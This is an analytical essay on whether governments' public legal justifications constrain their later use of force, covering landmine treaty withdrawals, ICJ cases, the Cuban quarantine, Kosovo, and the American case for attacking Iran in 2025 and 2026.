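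The United States made a similar argument for sending mines to Ukraine in late 2024. The mines should not explode once their batteries run down. Abramson reports that officials called the transfer a "limited exception" to their policy. The transfer was more awkward for Ukraine because it belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids members to acquire or use mines. Yet Ukraine had asked for the mines and received them, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

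Ukraine had probably broken its promise not to use antipersonnel mines before it announced that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found increasing signs that Ukraine had used these mines in 2024 and 2025, but could not tell how many. Ukraine notified the treaty's other members of the suspension in July 2025. According to Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025), Ukraine argued that a state could suspend some obligations while fighting an international war. Its foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines gave the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage".

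Ukraine's legal argument for suspending the treaty was weak. The words "never under any circumstances" plainly cover wartime, and the treaty contains no provision for suspension. A member can withdraw, but if it is at war when the six-month notice period ends, the withdrawal takes effect only after the war is over. This rule stops the governments most likely to want to leave from doing so lawfully. Ukraine, which had the strongest need to leave, tried suspension instead, although it was unlawful. In December 2025 the other members decided that Ukraine could not suspend the treaty and asked it to engage further.

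A state can avoid such arguments by denying the act outright. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, another member of the Mine Ban Treaty, of laying new mines along their border, and Cambodia denied it. If Thailand was right, Cambodia secretly broke the ban while still publicly supporting it.

### Leaving by the rules

Five European governments left the Mine Ban Treaty, so they did not need a strained interpretation of it. Ministers from Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal in a joint statement in March 2025, Finland followed in April, and all five had submitted formal notices by 20 August. They said Russia's invasion had changed their security and their armies needed freedom to choose how to defend their borders. The ministers who signed the March statement also promised to keep protecting civilians in war.

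Finland's parliament approved withdrawal from the landmine treaty by 157 votes to 18, and Poland's lower house did so by 413 to 15. Krebs and Jackson expect the domestic audience to be the one that can punish a government for contradicting its commitments, but in these countries that audience mostly wanted to withdraw.

Foreign criticism was mild too. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the treaty's members expressed "regret" in the final report and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak. Some delegations acknowledged the departing countries' security concerns, while others stressed that mines strike indiscriminately and denied that their military usefulness could outweigh the harm to people. The five had followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure, so critics could not say they had broken it.

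The larger problem was practical, because Finland had destroyed more than a million mines after joining the treaty and now had to rebuild its stockpile. FCNL, an American Quaker lobbying group, reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again, and that Poland has talked of stockpiling up to a million. The delay could matter more than any accusation of hypocrisy to an army that may have to fight before the factories are ready.

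Poland's withdrawal from the Ottawa landmine treaty took effect on 20 February 2026, and the treaty had 162 members by December, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Some of what members did earlier has lasted. Global Rift notes that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, which came to more than 55 million mines. Lithuania has left the cluster munitions treaty, but Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) still counts 124 member countries, probably including some that have signed without ratifying. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined that treaty.

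The United States has moved furthest from its 2014 position. On 2 December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded Biden's limits in a memo that the *Washington Post* reported on 19 December. Commanders may now decide where to use smart mines, anywhere in the world. FCNL says that the new policy also permits production and transfer, and puts the existing stockpile at about three million. Trump's first administration had kept the ban on long-lived mines, and Hegseth's memo likewise gave commanders authority over "non-persistent" mines. Clinton's 1996 distinction between the two kinds of mine has lasted longer than the near-ban that grew out of it.

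### Did the ban hold back anyone who felt threatened?

Norway is the best candidate for a case of rhetorical entrapment. It borders Russia but decided in 2025 to stay in the Mine Ban Treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. Norway had also hosted the negotiations on the treaty's text, so leaving would have conspicuously contradicted its earlier position. But Norway has campaigned against these weapons for decades and may believe what it says. Norway may also have had less use for mines than Finland, because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometers long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is more than six times as long.

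The five governments that left offer some weaker evidence. They stayed for more than three years after the invasion, and their earlier promise may have made them hesitate. They may equally have waited because Russia's army was busy in Ukraine, or because they still trusted American protection. Distinguishing between these explanations would require internal records.

The record of the two treaties is fairly discouraging. Britain and the United States gave up weapons that their armed forces wanted to keep, partly because of their own earlier statements, but neither expected to need those weapons soon. Once governments saw a serious threat, their commitments affected how long they took to rearm and how they explained it. Apart from Norway, whose motives are unclear, it is hard to name a government that wanted mines for its own defense and went without them because of what it had said.

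Finland and Poland could leave the landmine treaty by giving six months' notice. A government that regrets a legal argument about self-defense has no similar way to withdraw it, and its letter to the Security Council stays on file, so legal arguments might be harder to escape than treaties. But the government can still describe a new case as an exception, as the United States did in 2024. Morse and Pratt found this defense the hardest to rebut.

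## Do self-serving legal arguments confirm the rules on force or loosen them?

A government that calls its attack an exception also accepts that there is a rule. The International Court of Justice relied on this point in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had armed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and had laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. It said it was defending El Salvador against Nicaragua. The Court rejected this defense, but held in paragraph 186 of its judgment that a state confirms a rule when it appears to break it but appeals to an exception within it, even if the exception doesn't apply.

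Customary law binds states without a treaty. To establish a custom, the Court looks for a general practice and for *opinio juris*, the belief of states that the law requires or allows the practice. A custom can exist even if states don't always follow it. When a state departs from one, the Court asks whether governments treated the act as a breach or as a sign of a new rule, and the state's own explanation is part of the evidence. American officials had given political reasons for opposing Nicaragua, such as its ideology and armaments, but had never presented them as legal grounds for intervention, so the Court saw no attempt to create a new right.

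Although *opinio juris* means belief, courts mostly infer it from what governments say. An insincere appeal to self-defense therefore supports the ban on force about as well as a sincere one.

The Court also used a self-serving American argument against the United States. An American reservation prevented the Court from applying the UN Charter in this case. American lawyers then argued that customary law on force was identical to the Charter, which would have left the Court with no law to apply. The Court kept the case anyway and cited the argument as evidence that the United States accepted the ban on force as customary law.

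None of this restrained the American government. It had stopped taking part in the case before the judgment, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In the same year Congress approved $100 million in new aid for the contras. A rule can survive a violation in the way paragraph 186 describes without preventing the next one.

### When the exception grows

The Court accepted that custom may change if a state relies on a new right or an unprecedented exception and other states share the view in principle. A government that openly asks for a new exception is in effect proposing an amendment, which other states can refuse.

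The Court's reasoning is harder to apply when an old exception acquires a new meaning. Suppose a government bombs a weapons plant that is years from completion and calls this self-defense. By the Court's reasoning, the government has confirmed the ban on force, because it appealed to an exception within the rule. But if other governments accept the argument, the ban will forbid less than before. The judgment does not settle when a broader reading of an exception amounts to a new exception.

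Self-serving claims sometimes become law. The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, gives the example of President Harry Truman's 1945 claim to the American continental shelf, the shallow seabed off the coast. Other countries made similar claims, and by 1958 a treaty included the main idea. Every coastal state could gain from copying Truman, but a wider right to attack is less attractive because a government that accepts it could itself be lawfully attacked in more situations. That gives weaker states in particular a reason to object, and most governments that spoke after the Osiraq strike did object.

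### When the law holds a state to its words

A state can also bind itself legally by a public statement. The leading case is the International Court of Justice (1974) judgment on French nuclear tests. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and France refused to appear. While the case was pending, the French president said the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere. In September the foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France was ready to test underground and would start the next year. Australia's attorney-general thought this statement gave his country no legal protection. In October the defense minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. The Court held that the French statements, taken together, bound France, and that Australia had therefore already got what it sued for.

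To be bound by its promise to stop testing, France had to make it publicly and with the intention of being bound. No other state had to accept the promise or give anything in return. The Court inferred France's intention from the words and the circumstances, although France maintained that no rule required it to stop. An earlier French note had said the tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". The defense minister left this phrase out and acknowledged the omission when someone pointed it out, and the Court concluded that the qualification no longer applied.

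France did stop testing in the atmosphere, but it could already test underground, so the promise required it to give up fairly little. In 1995 it announced a new series of underground tests. New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case, and the Court refused because its earlier judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

The International Law Commission later drew general principles from this and similar cases. A declaration binds a state only if someone with authority to commit the state makes it publicly, in clear and specific terms, and shows a will to be bound. If its scope is in doubt, the obligation must be read narrowly. The state cannot revoke it arbitrarily, but a fundamental change in circumstances may justify doing so.

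In the International Court of Justice's *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), Bolivia tried to hold Chile to its past statements. Bolivia has no coast, and for about a century Chilean officials had said at various times that they were willing to discuss giving it access to the Pacific. The Court found that they had expressed willingness to negotiate but had not promised to do so. Bolivia also argued that the statements together might create a duty even if no single one did, but the Court rejected this too.

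Bolivia also invoked estoppel, a doctrine that stops a state from going back on a statement after another state has relied on it. The statement must be clear and consistent and come from an authorized official. The other state must also have relied on it reasonably and, as a result, lost something or given the speaker a benefit, so inconsistency alone is not enough. Bolivia could not show that it had changed its position in this way. Daudet, in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Daudet*, agreed on this point, although Bolivia had chosen him to sit on the case and he thought Chile had "blow[n] hot and cold".

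| | France on atmospheric tests | Chile on access to the sea | A typical justification for an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state promise future conduct? | Yes | No, it says it is willing to talk | No, it explains something it has done |
| Are the terms clear and specific? | Yes | No | Perhaps, but only about this attack |
| Has another state relied on it and lost by doing so? | The Court did not require this | Bolivia could not show it | Rarely |
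| Is the state legally bound? | Yes | No | Usually not |

The last column shows why a legal reason for using force seldom binds a state formally. A government that says it attacked because enemy missiles were an hour from launch is explaining why that attack was lawful, without promising to wait until the last hour next time. The rule of narrow reading makes it hard to read such a promise into the statement. A neighbor could plead estoppel only if it had relied on the statement, for example by scrapping its air defenses.

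A president who added "and we will never attack on any lesser ground" would come much closer to the French case. Governments have little reason to make that promise. Israel's 1985 undertaking did concern future conduct, but it let Israel decide which nuclear facilities were peaceful.

Estoppel protects a state that relied on another state's words, but rhetorical entrapment requires only an audience that notices and cares when a state contradicts itself.

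### The Cuban quarantine

The best evidence of legal restraint comes from October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy's advisers considered an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. Kennedy chose a blockade limited to offensive weapons and called it a quarantine, partly because lawyers traditionally regarded a blockade as an act of war.

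Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser during the crisis, described the legal choices in his 1974 book *The Cuban Missile Crisis*. Self-defense was the obvious argument, and Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, thought it was good enough. State Department lawyers preferred to rely on the Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body that could recommend joint measures under a 1947 defense treaty. The OAS backed the quarantine on 23 October with no votes against, and the navy began enforcing it the next day.

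Chayes thought that claiming self-defense under Article 51 would have stretched the words "armed attack" too far, since neither Cuba nor the Soviet Union had attacked anyone. If placing threatening weapons near another country counted as an attack, each government could decide for itself when to use force, and nobody would have a standard for criticizing its decision. In his view, the argument would have shown that the United States did not take the law very seriously. The Soviet Union could also have used the same argument, because it was within range of American missiles in Turkey.

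Other lawyers disputed the argument Chayes preferred. Quincy Wright, a leading international lawyer, considered the quarantine illegal because the Charter forbids regional bodies to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization. American officials replied that the OAS had only recommended action, and that the Council had tacitly accepted the quarantine by not condemning it. The second reply is weak because the United States could have vetoed any condemnation. Myres McDougal of Yale thought self-defense would have been a sound argument after all.

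Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, rejected the whole discussion. He had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, and in 1963 he told a meeting of international lawyers that law did not deal with such questions of ultimate power.

Acheson's view is hard to refute. Kennedy announced the quarantine the evening before the OAS voted, so he committed himself without waiting for its permission. He also had strong reasons to avoid an air strike, which would have killed Soviet soldiers and left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, little time to back down. The OAS resolution recommended armed force, if necessary, to stop the missiles from becoming an active threat, so American lawyers could have cited it to defend an air strike too.

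There is better evidence that law restrained what the government said. American lawyers could have made a simple self-defense argument but rejected it, at least partly because of what it would allow other states to do. They chose a narrower justification before any contradiction could arise.

In his speech announcing the quarantine, Kennedy said that a nation could be in great danger before anyone fired a weapon. His lawyers kept that idea out of the formal legal case, but this did not stop a later president from using it. In October 2002, President George W. Bush quoted the speech to support acting against Iraq before it could attack.

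The idea of self-defense may have done more to restrain a Soviet officer during the crisis. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, recounts how American ships dropped practice depth charges near the submarine *B-59*, which carried nuclear torpedoes. Its second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent to firing one because he believed that the ships were not attacking and that firing would therefore not be self-defense. If this account is right, Arkhipov was restrained by a principle he actually held rather than by any public statement.

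### A ban that permits

The political scientist Ian Hurd thinks scholars pay too much attention to whether law restrains governments and too little to what it lets them do. In *The permissive power of the ban on war*, Hurd (2016) argues that the Charter changed which wars a government can justify more than it outlawed war. Wars for conquest, profit or honor became illegal, but a war of self-defense now had the backing of law. Quentin Skinner's cynic had to fit his project to respectable words, and Hurd adds that such words, once they exist, make some projects easier.

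In Hurd's account, governments have since lengthened the period in which they claim self-defense. Harold Stassen, a member of the American delegation that helped draft the Charter in 1945, said the delegation did not want states to use self-defense before an armed attack had happened. The United States later claimed a right to do so. It also claimed self-defense when it bombed Libya in 1986, some ten days after a bombing at a Berlin nightclub. Under Article 51, the right to self-defense is supposed to end once the Security Council has taken the necessary measures, but governments did not stop fighting when the Council took up Kuwait in 1990 or Afghanistan in 2001.

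States have also stretched self-defense geographically, claiming it when they rescued citizens abroad, protected friendly governments, or killed members of armed groups far from their own borders. Hurd concludes that the "self" in self-defense has grown from a state's territory to its interests.

Hurd calls the resulting law "infrangible", meaning that a state cannot break it while pursuing its own security. Compliance can then rise without any change in the state's behavior. Suppose a state attacks five times, and only one of those attacks responds to an armed attack. Under a strict reading of the law, 20 percent of its attacks are lawful. If other states come to accept force against imminent attacks, and two more cases fit, the figure rises to 60 percent. If they accept force against any serious threat, it may reach 100 percent.

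This is a good warning against measuring the law's influence by counting lawful wars. But "infrangible" goes too far, because governments do reject claims of self-defense. The UN General Assembly condemned the 1986 raid on Libya, which Hurd uses as an example of stretching self-defense. A state's claim changes the law only when other states accept it. Hurd also describes anticipatory self-defense as widely accepted in principle, which Ruys disputes.

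Hurd accepts some of this. In a shorter article, *Laws of War*, Hurd (2017) notes that self-defense cannot be stretched without limit and that many governments have been widely condemned for stretching it too far. He also grants that needing a legal reason makes some acts harder, particularly wars with no plausible connection to security. But he thinks the law has generally moved toward permitting force since 1945.

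To show that law caused wars, Hurd would need cases in which a government attacked because it had a legal argument and would otherwise have held back. He doesn't claim to have shown this, and says that we can't infer from the change in justifications how often states fight. Like those who argue that law restrains states, he has better evidence about what governments said than about what they would have done without the law.

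### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

The American bombing of Islamic State in Syria is a useful test of Hurd's argument. The group had attacked Iraq from Syrian territory, and Iraq had asked the United States for help, but the Syrian government had not agreed to the bombing. In September 2014 the United States told the Security Council that a state may defend itself on another state's territory if the government there is unwilling or unable to stop the attacks.

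In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice described an armed attack by irregular fighters as one in which a state sends them or is substantially involved. It held that merely giving rebels weapons or supplies was not an armed attack. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine does not require a link between the fighters and the host government, which may be too weak to control its own territory or may be fighting the same group. It extends self-defense, though it still requires an attack.

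Canada, Australia and Turkey made similar arguments about Syria in 2015. Germany and Belgium were more careful, and stressed that the Syrian government had lost control of the area. Many other states object to broad readings of Article 51. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 120 members, has said that the article is restrictive and that states should not rewrite or reinterpret it.

Most governments said nothing about the legal argument, and it's unclear how much their silence counts. In the Bolivian case, the International Court of Justice repeated that silence can amount to consent only when another state's conduct calls for a response. Lawyers disagree about whether a letter to the Security Council calls for one. A small country may also stay silent because it dislikes Islamic State or does not want a quarrel with Washington.

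The doctrine supports Hurd's account of how powerful states use the law of self-defense, but it does not show that they have changed the law for everyone. The American letter confirmed the general ban, consistent with paragraph 186, but it also made the ban easier to get around for any state with an armed group across its border.

Other governments had already seen that they could make similar arguments. In September 2002, a year after the United States invoked self-defense against al-Qaeda, President Vladimir Putin told the Security Council that Russia might act against Chechen fighters in Georgia if Georgia could not control them. The United States opposed this. In 2018 Turkey invoked self-defense when it attacked the YPG in northern Syria. This Kurdish militia was the main American partner on the ground against Islamic State. The United States urged Turkey to show restraint but kept its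 own legal argument.

The American argument covered armed groups but not the Syrian army, which American aircraft mostly left alone. But after Russia joined the war on Syria's side in 2015, fear of fighting Russia would have been reason enough to avoid attacking that army.

### Kosovo as a borrowed precedent

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its forces from killing and expelling Albanians in Kosovo. Yugoslavia had not attacked a NATO member, and the Security Council had not authorized the bombing. According to Hurd, Britain called the bombing a justified exception to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, and Belgium defended its legality before the International Court of Justice. Most other NATO members avoided claiming a general right to use force for such purposes. Germany's foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, had warned in 1998 that the decision to threaten force must not become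 a precedent.

A precedent about secession soon followed the one about force. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, and the United States recognized it the next day. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said Kosovo's circumstances were so unusual that no other region could treat it as a precedent. Russia opposed the declaration, and Putin warned that the argument would end up hurting the governments that had made it.

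Six months later, Georgian forces attacked Tskhinvali, the capital of the breakaway region of South Ossetia, where Russian peacekeepers were stationed. Russia invaded and told the Security Council that it was defending its peacekeepers and citizens. Russian officials also spoke of genocide and said about 2,000 civilians had died, though Russian investigators later counted 162. At the end of August, Russia recognized South Ossetia and another breakaway region, Abkhazia, as independent. President Dmitry Medvedev argued that nobody could deny these peoples what the West had given Kosovo's Albanians.

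In 2009, an EU-sponsored inquiry led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini found that Georgia had no legal justification for shelling Tskhinvali, and that Russia could lawfully defend its peacekeepers but had gone far beyond this. It also held that Russia could not rely on humanitarian intervention, because Russia had always rejected that argument over Kosovo. This reasoning resembles estoppel, but it did not require another state to have relied on Russia's earlier position. Russia kept its troops in South Ossetia and Abkhazia despite the findings.

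Russia cited Kosovo's independence in support of its own clients while continuing to call that independence illegal. Few other governments accepted the precedent. Only a handful of governments recognized South Ossetia and Abkhazia, compared with about a hundred that have recognized Kosovo. When Putin defended the annexation of Crimea in 2014, he quoted an American legal submission in favor of Kosovo's independence. The General Assembly nevertheless rejected the Crimean referendum by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions.

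Russia's borrowing of their legal arguments clearly embarrassed Western governments and made their criticism of Russia easier to answer. Cases where it made them give up something they wanted are much harder to find. The United States did not withdraw its recognition of Kosovo. Britain used its humanitarian argument again in 2013, when it proposed striking Syria over chemical weapons, and in 2018, when it carried out strikes there. Parliament blocked the 2013 strike by 285 votes to 272, but memories of the Iraq war and doubts about the plan probably mattered more than Russia's conduct in Georgia.

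Britain had by then set conditions for using the argument. It required convincing evidence of extreme suffering, no practical alternative to force, and no more force than was needed to relieve the suffering. Critics can cite these specific conditions against a later British government. But they would rule out few of the humanitarian operations that Britain is likely to want, and Britain decides for itself when to act on them.

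The fear that other states would copy them probably affected what NATO governments said in 1999 more than what they did. Most of them wanted to bomb Yugoslavia but did not want to give Russia or anyone else a general right to do the same, so they bombed it and left their legal argument vague.

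## Did the legal case for striking Iran in 2025 limit the United States in 2026?

NATO was vague about its legal reasons for intervening in Kosovo, which left later critics little to quote. The United States put much more in writing when it bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, in a letter to the Security Council setting out its legal reasons. Eight months later it attacked Iran again, on a far larger scale. The same administration explained both attacks in writing, so its reasons are unusually easy to compare.

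### What Washington said about Osiraq

The United States voted for the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* (1981), which condemned Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor as a clear violation of the Charter. After the vote, at the Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that the American judgment of the raid rested "solely" on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means.

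Taken literally, that committed the United States to very little, because a state that had tried diplomacy and failed might still bomb a rival's reactor. But Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who helped draft letters to the Council on the use of force, quotes a broader American position on the same raid in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). According to that position, the raid was unlawful because nobody had evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and even a state's capacity to destroy another was not enough to justify using force against it.

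Later administrations could therefore choose which 1981 position to be consistent with. In 2025 and 2026, American diplomats took care to claim that they had exhausted peaceful means. This may show Kirkpatrick's influence, but any lawyer arguing that force was necessary would have made the same claim.

### The letter of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), the American chargé d'affaires, Dorothy Shea, called the American strikes collective self-defense of Israel. She said they were meant to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and stop it from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon. She wrote that the United States had directed its force "solely against the Iranian nuclear programme" and had acted because "peaceful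 measures were exhausted".

The letter set few limits on a later attack. The word "solely" applied to only one operation. Shea also listed more than four decades of Iranian hostility and reserved the right to respond to future attacks "or threats of attacks". At most, a critic could use the letter to argue that Washington should try diplomacy again before it next used force.

Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, replied point by point in the Iranian Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 June 2025* (2025). He quoted the claim about peaceful measures and answered that Iran had been preparing for another round of talks, set for 15 June, when Israel attacked. He cited Resolution 487, which the United States had voted for, and argued that the bombed sites were under IAEA inspection, as Osiraq had been. He also treated Shea's letter as an admission that the United States had used force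 illegally.

Finucane (2025), in *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran*, objected that Shea had not identified which Iranian attack on Israel justified the American attack on Iran. Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, but both times after Israeli attacks on Iranian or allied officials.

### The war that had ended

American politicians were less careful than the lawyers. Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear facilities and announced the "Official END" of what he called the 12 Day War. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, also spoke of "the end of the 12-day war". In October 2025 the State Department posted that Trump had ended "8 wars in 8 months", including the one between Iran and Israel.

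These were boasts rather than legal arguments, but they were harder to reconcile with a second attack than anything in Shea's letter. The nuclear danger was presumably less urgent if the facilities were gone, and a new attack needed a new justification if the war was over.

### New reasons for a new attack

The second campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. According to Khachatryan's *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026), the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in twelve hours and killed Iran's supreme leader. At first American officials gave different reasons, which the Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen describe in *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026). Michael Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, presented 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks. Trump said Iran had been about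 to attack first. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, suggested that Iran would have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone, then walked this back. The administration's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack.

By 10 March the United States had settled on an argument. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), Waltz called the campaign "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that Shea's letter had addressed. Shea had used almost the same words about the conflict between Iran and Israel, but Waltz applied them to a conflict to which the United States was a party.

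Waltz also wrote that peaceful measures had "once again been attempted and exhausted", although Omani mediators had said shortly before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week. The United States, which had said its 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's facilities, now called those strikes "crippling" and said Iran was trying to rebuild. Its aims had also grown to include destroying Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy. One stated aim was to keep trade moving through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran closed only after the war had begun.

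The US State Department published the fullest version on 21 April, in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), by its Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein. Lewis and Zengerle (2026) reported in *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades* that it appeared days before a deadline for Congress to approve the war. Rubinstein argued that the conflict had continued since at least June 2025, so the United States did not have to show that a new attack was imminent. He said explicitly that his argument did not rely on imminence.

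Rubinstein also wrote that no party had unilaterally declared an end to hostilities after June 2025. Three days later, in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), Finucane used the government's own words against it, citing Trump's "Official END" and the department's post about eight wars.

In a footnote to the statement, Rubinstein came close to a preventive doctrine, writing that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack by Iran or another "rogue regime" would come before that regime had a weapon. Israel could have defended the Osiraq raid in much the same way. Rubinstein neither based the American case on this reasoning nor rejected it.

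### "Terminated"

The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, limits a president to 60 days of hostilities that Congress has not authorized. The deadline for the Iran war was 1 May, more than three weeks after a ceasefire. That day Trump told Congress that the deadline didn't apply because hostilities had "terminated", but he also made clear that the war might be far from over, according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026).

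So the administration held that a ceasefire in June 2025 had not ended the conflict with Iran, and that a ceasefire in April 2026 had ended hostilities. Its lawyers could reply that "hostilities" in an American statute and "armed conflict" in international law mean different things. But Rubinstein had relied on a Pentagon manual's test for when "hostilities" end, which makes that reply harder to defend. Finucane had already pointed out that if the conflict had continued since June 2025, the 60 days had long since run out.

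The two presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June that was supposed to stop the fighting. Later that month, Iran accused the United States of breaking the memorandum's first article with new air strikes, according to *Тегеран обвинил США в нарушении Устава ООН из-за авиаударов* (2026) from the Russian news site Век. On 7 July, Iranian forces struck three tankers, and the United States bombed Iran the same night. Iran reported the American strikes to the Security Council, according to *Iran formally notifies UN Security Council of fresh US violations* (2026) from the Iranian state outlet PressTV.

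Trump then notified Congress that hostilities had resumed on 7 July, citing Iran's breach of the memorandum. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) explains that this opened a new 60-day period. Because the administration had said that the first round was over, it had to file a new notice, but the notice gave it more time. Congress had passed resolutions to end American involvement, so at least one domestic audience was paying attention.

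The argument about self-defense had changed little by November. EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026) describes an article in which Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued that future risks alone do not justify self-defense. American officials still cited the protection of U.S. forces and Israel.

| American statement | What it committed the United States to | Who took it up later | What the United States did |
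|---|---|---|---|
| 1981: Israel had not exhausted peaceful means | Trying diplomacy before bombing a nuclear site | Iran cited the resolution that Washington had supported | Claimed twice that it had exhausted diplomacy |
| 1981: military capacity alone does not justify force | Showing an actual or planned attack | Finucane | Pleaded an existing conflict instead |
| June 2025: the strikes defended Israel in a long conflict | Very little, beyond trying diplomacy again | Iran disputed it, and Waltz and Rubinstein built on it | Used it to justify the 2026 campaign |
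| June–October 2025: the war was over | Justifying any new attack afresh | Finucane | Argued that the conflict had never ended |
| May 2026: hostilities had "terminated" | Notifying Congress of any new fighting | Trump, in the July notice | Began a new 60-day period |

### Can one conflict cover two wars?

International lawyers separate the law on when a state may resort to force (*jus ad bellum*) from the law on how it must fight (*jus in bello*). Rubinstein's argument moves between the two. It begins with the right of Israel and the United States to defend themselves against attacks by Iran and the armed groups it supports. Those attacks produced an armed conflict. To decide whether the conflict had ended, Rubinstein used a test from the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which a conflict ends when military operations have stopped and are unlikely to resume. Both sides spent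 the months after June 2025 preparing to fight again, so Rubinstein concluded that the conflict was still going on, and that a state in a continuing conflict does not have to show again that force is necessary and proportionate.

The objection is that the ICRC test belongs to the law on how wars are fought, which does not determine which side was entitled to attack. The capture of a single soldier can be enough to make that law apply, so that the soldier is protected. Finucane gives the example of Russia, whose armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014 did not make its 2022 invasion lawful. If Rubinstein's reasoning were right, a state holding one prisoner from an old border clash could launch a full-scale war without justifying it.

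Rubinstein's main authority, a 2016 speech by an earlier Legal Adviser, Brian Egan, is also weaker than it looks. Speaking about the campaign against Islamic State, Egan said that a state that had lawfully used force against an armed group did not need to reassess imminence before each later action, as long as hostilities had not ended. Rubinstein extended this from armed groups to states, and from imminence to necessity and proportionality. Finucane points out that the government said in a document from the same year that necessity and proportionality still apply during an ongoing conflict.

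A better defense would rely on an ongoing attack rather than an ongoing conflict. A country under attack does not have to justify itself again before every battle. If its enemy uses a ceasefire to prepare the next attack, a rule that makes the defender wait rewards the enemy and discourages ceasefires. Rubinstein made the related point that a state should not lose its right of self-defense because it tried in good faith to negotiate. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein went further and argued that a war of self-defense may continue until the enemy is no longer a military threat.

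This argument had serious supporters in 2025. According to a critic at the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Corn and Kittrie held that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict when Israel attacked that June, so only the law on how wars are fought applied. Shany and Cohen argued that Israel was still defending itself against an ongoing attack, because Iran had been so deeply involved in the attacks its allies began on Israel in October 2023.

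But Shany and Cohen found the 2026 campaign harder to justify, because Israel had since reached ceasefires with Iran and Hamas and the June strikes had set back the nuclear program. Their doubts count heavily against the argument because they had accepted it in 2025. The argument is weaker still for the United States, because Rubinstein named no Iranian attack on it or Israel between June 2025 and the new campaign. Khachatryan holds that a ceasefire ends the armed attack, so any later use of force requires a new attack. Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) is among the works that defend the campaign's legality, though it accepts that a large part of the profession disagrees.

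Iran could use the theory as well. It regards itself as the victim of the June 2025 attacks. If a victim may resume fighting at any time until peace is secure, Iran could have claimed a right to bomb American bases that autumn without waiting for another attack. Noel Dorr raised the same question about Osiraq, and Rubinstein's only answer is that Iran started the conflict. According to Times of Oman's *Tehran cites UN self-defence clause for retaliatory strikes on US* (2026), Iran did invoke Article 51 in June 2026, but for strikes it described as a response to new American ones.

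### Did the earlier words bind, fail or help?

There is some evidence that the 2025 legal case limited the United States in 2026. The president had said publicly that he did not need international law, yet his diplomats still argued self-defense and claimed to have tried diplomacy. Rubinstein argued that a war the president had declared over was still going on, when it would have been simpler to claim a right to destroy any hostile state's nuclear program. Finucane, who rejects nearly everything else in the official case, accepts that the United States has never adopted preventive self-defense.

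All of this concerns what officials wrote, and none of it shows that they gave up an attack. The closest they came to restraint was the talks in late 2025 and early 2026. If officials negotiated because they knew they would have to tell the Council that diplomacy had failed, the need for a legal reason at least delayed the war. But Trump may simply have wanted a deal, and the attack came before the mediators had finished.

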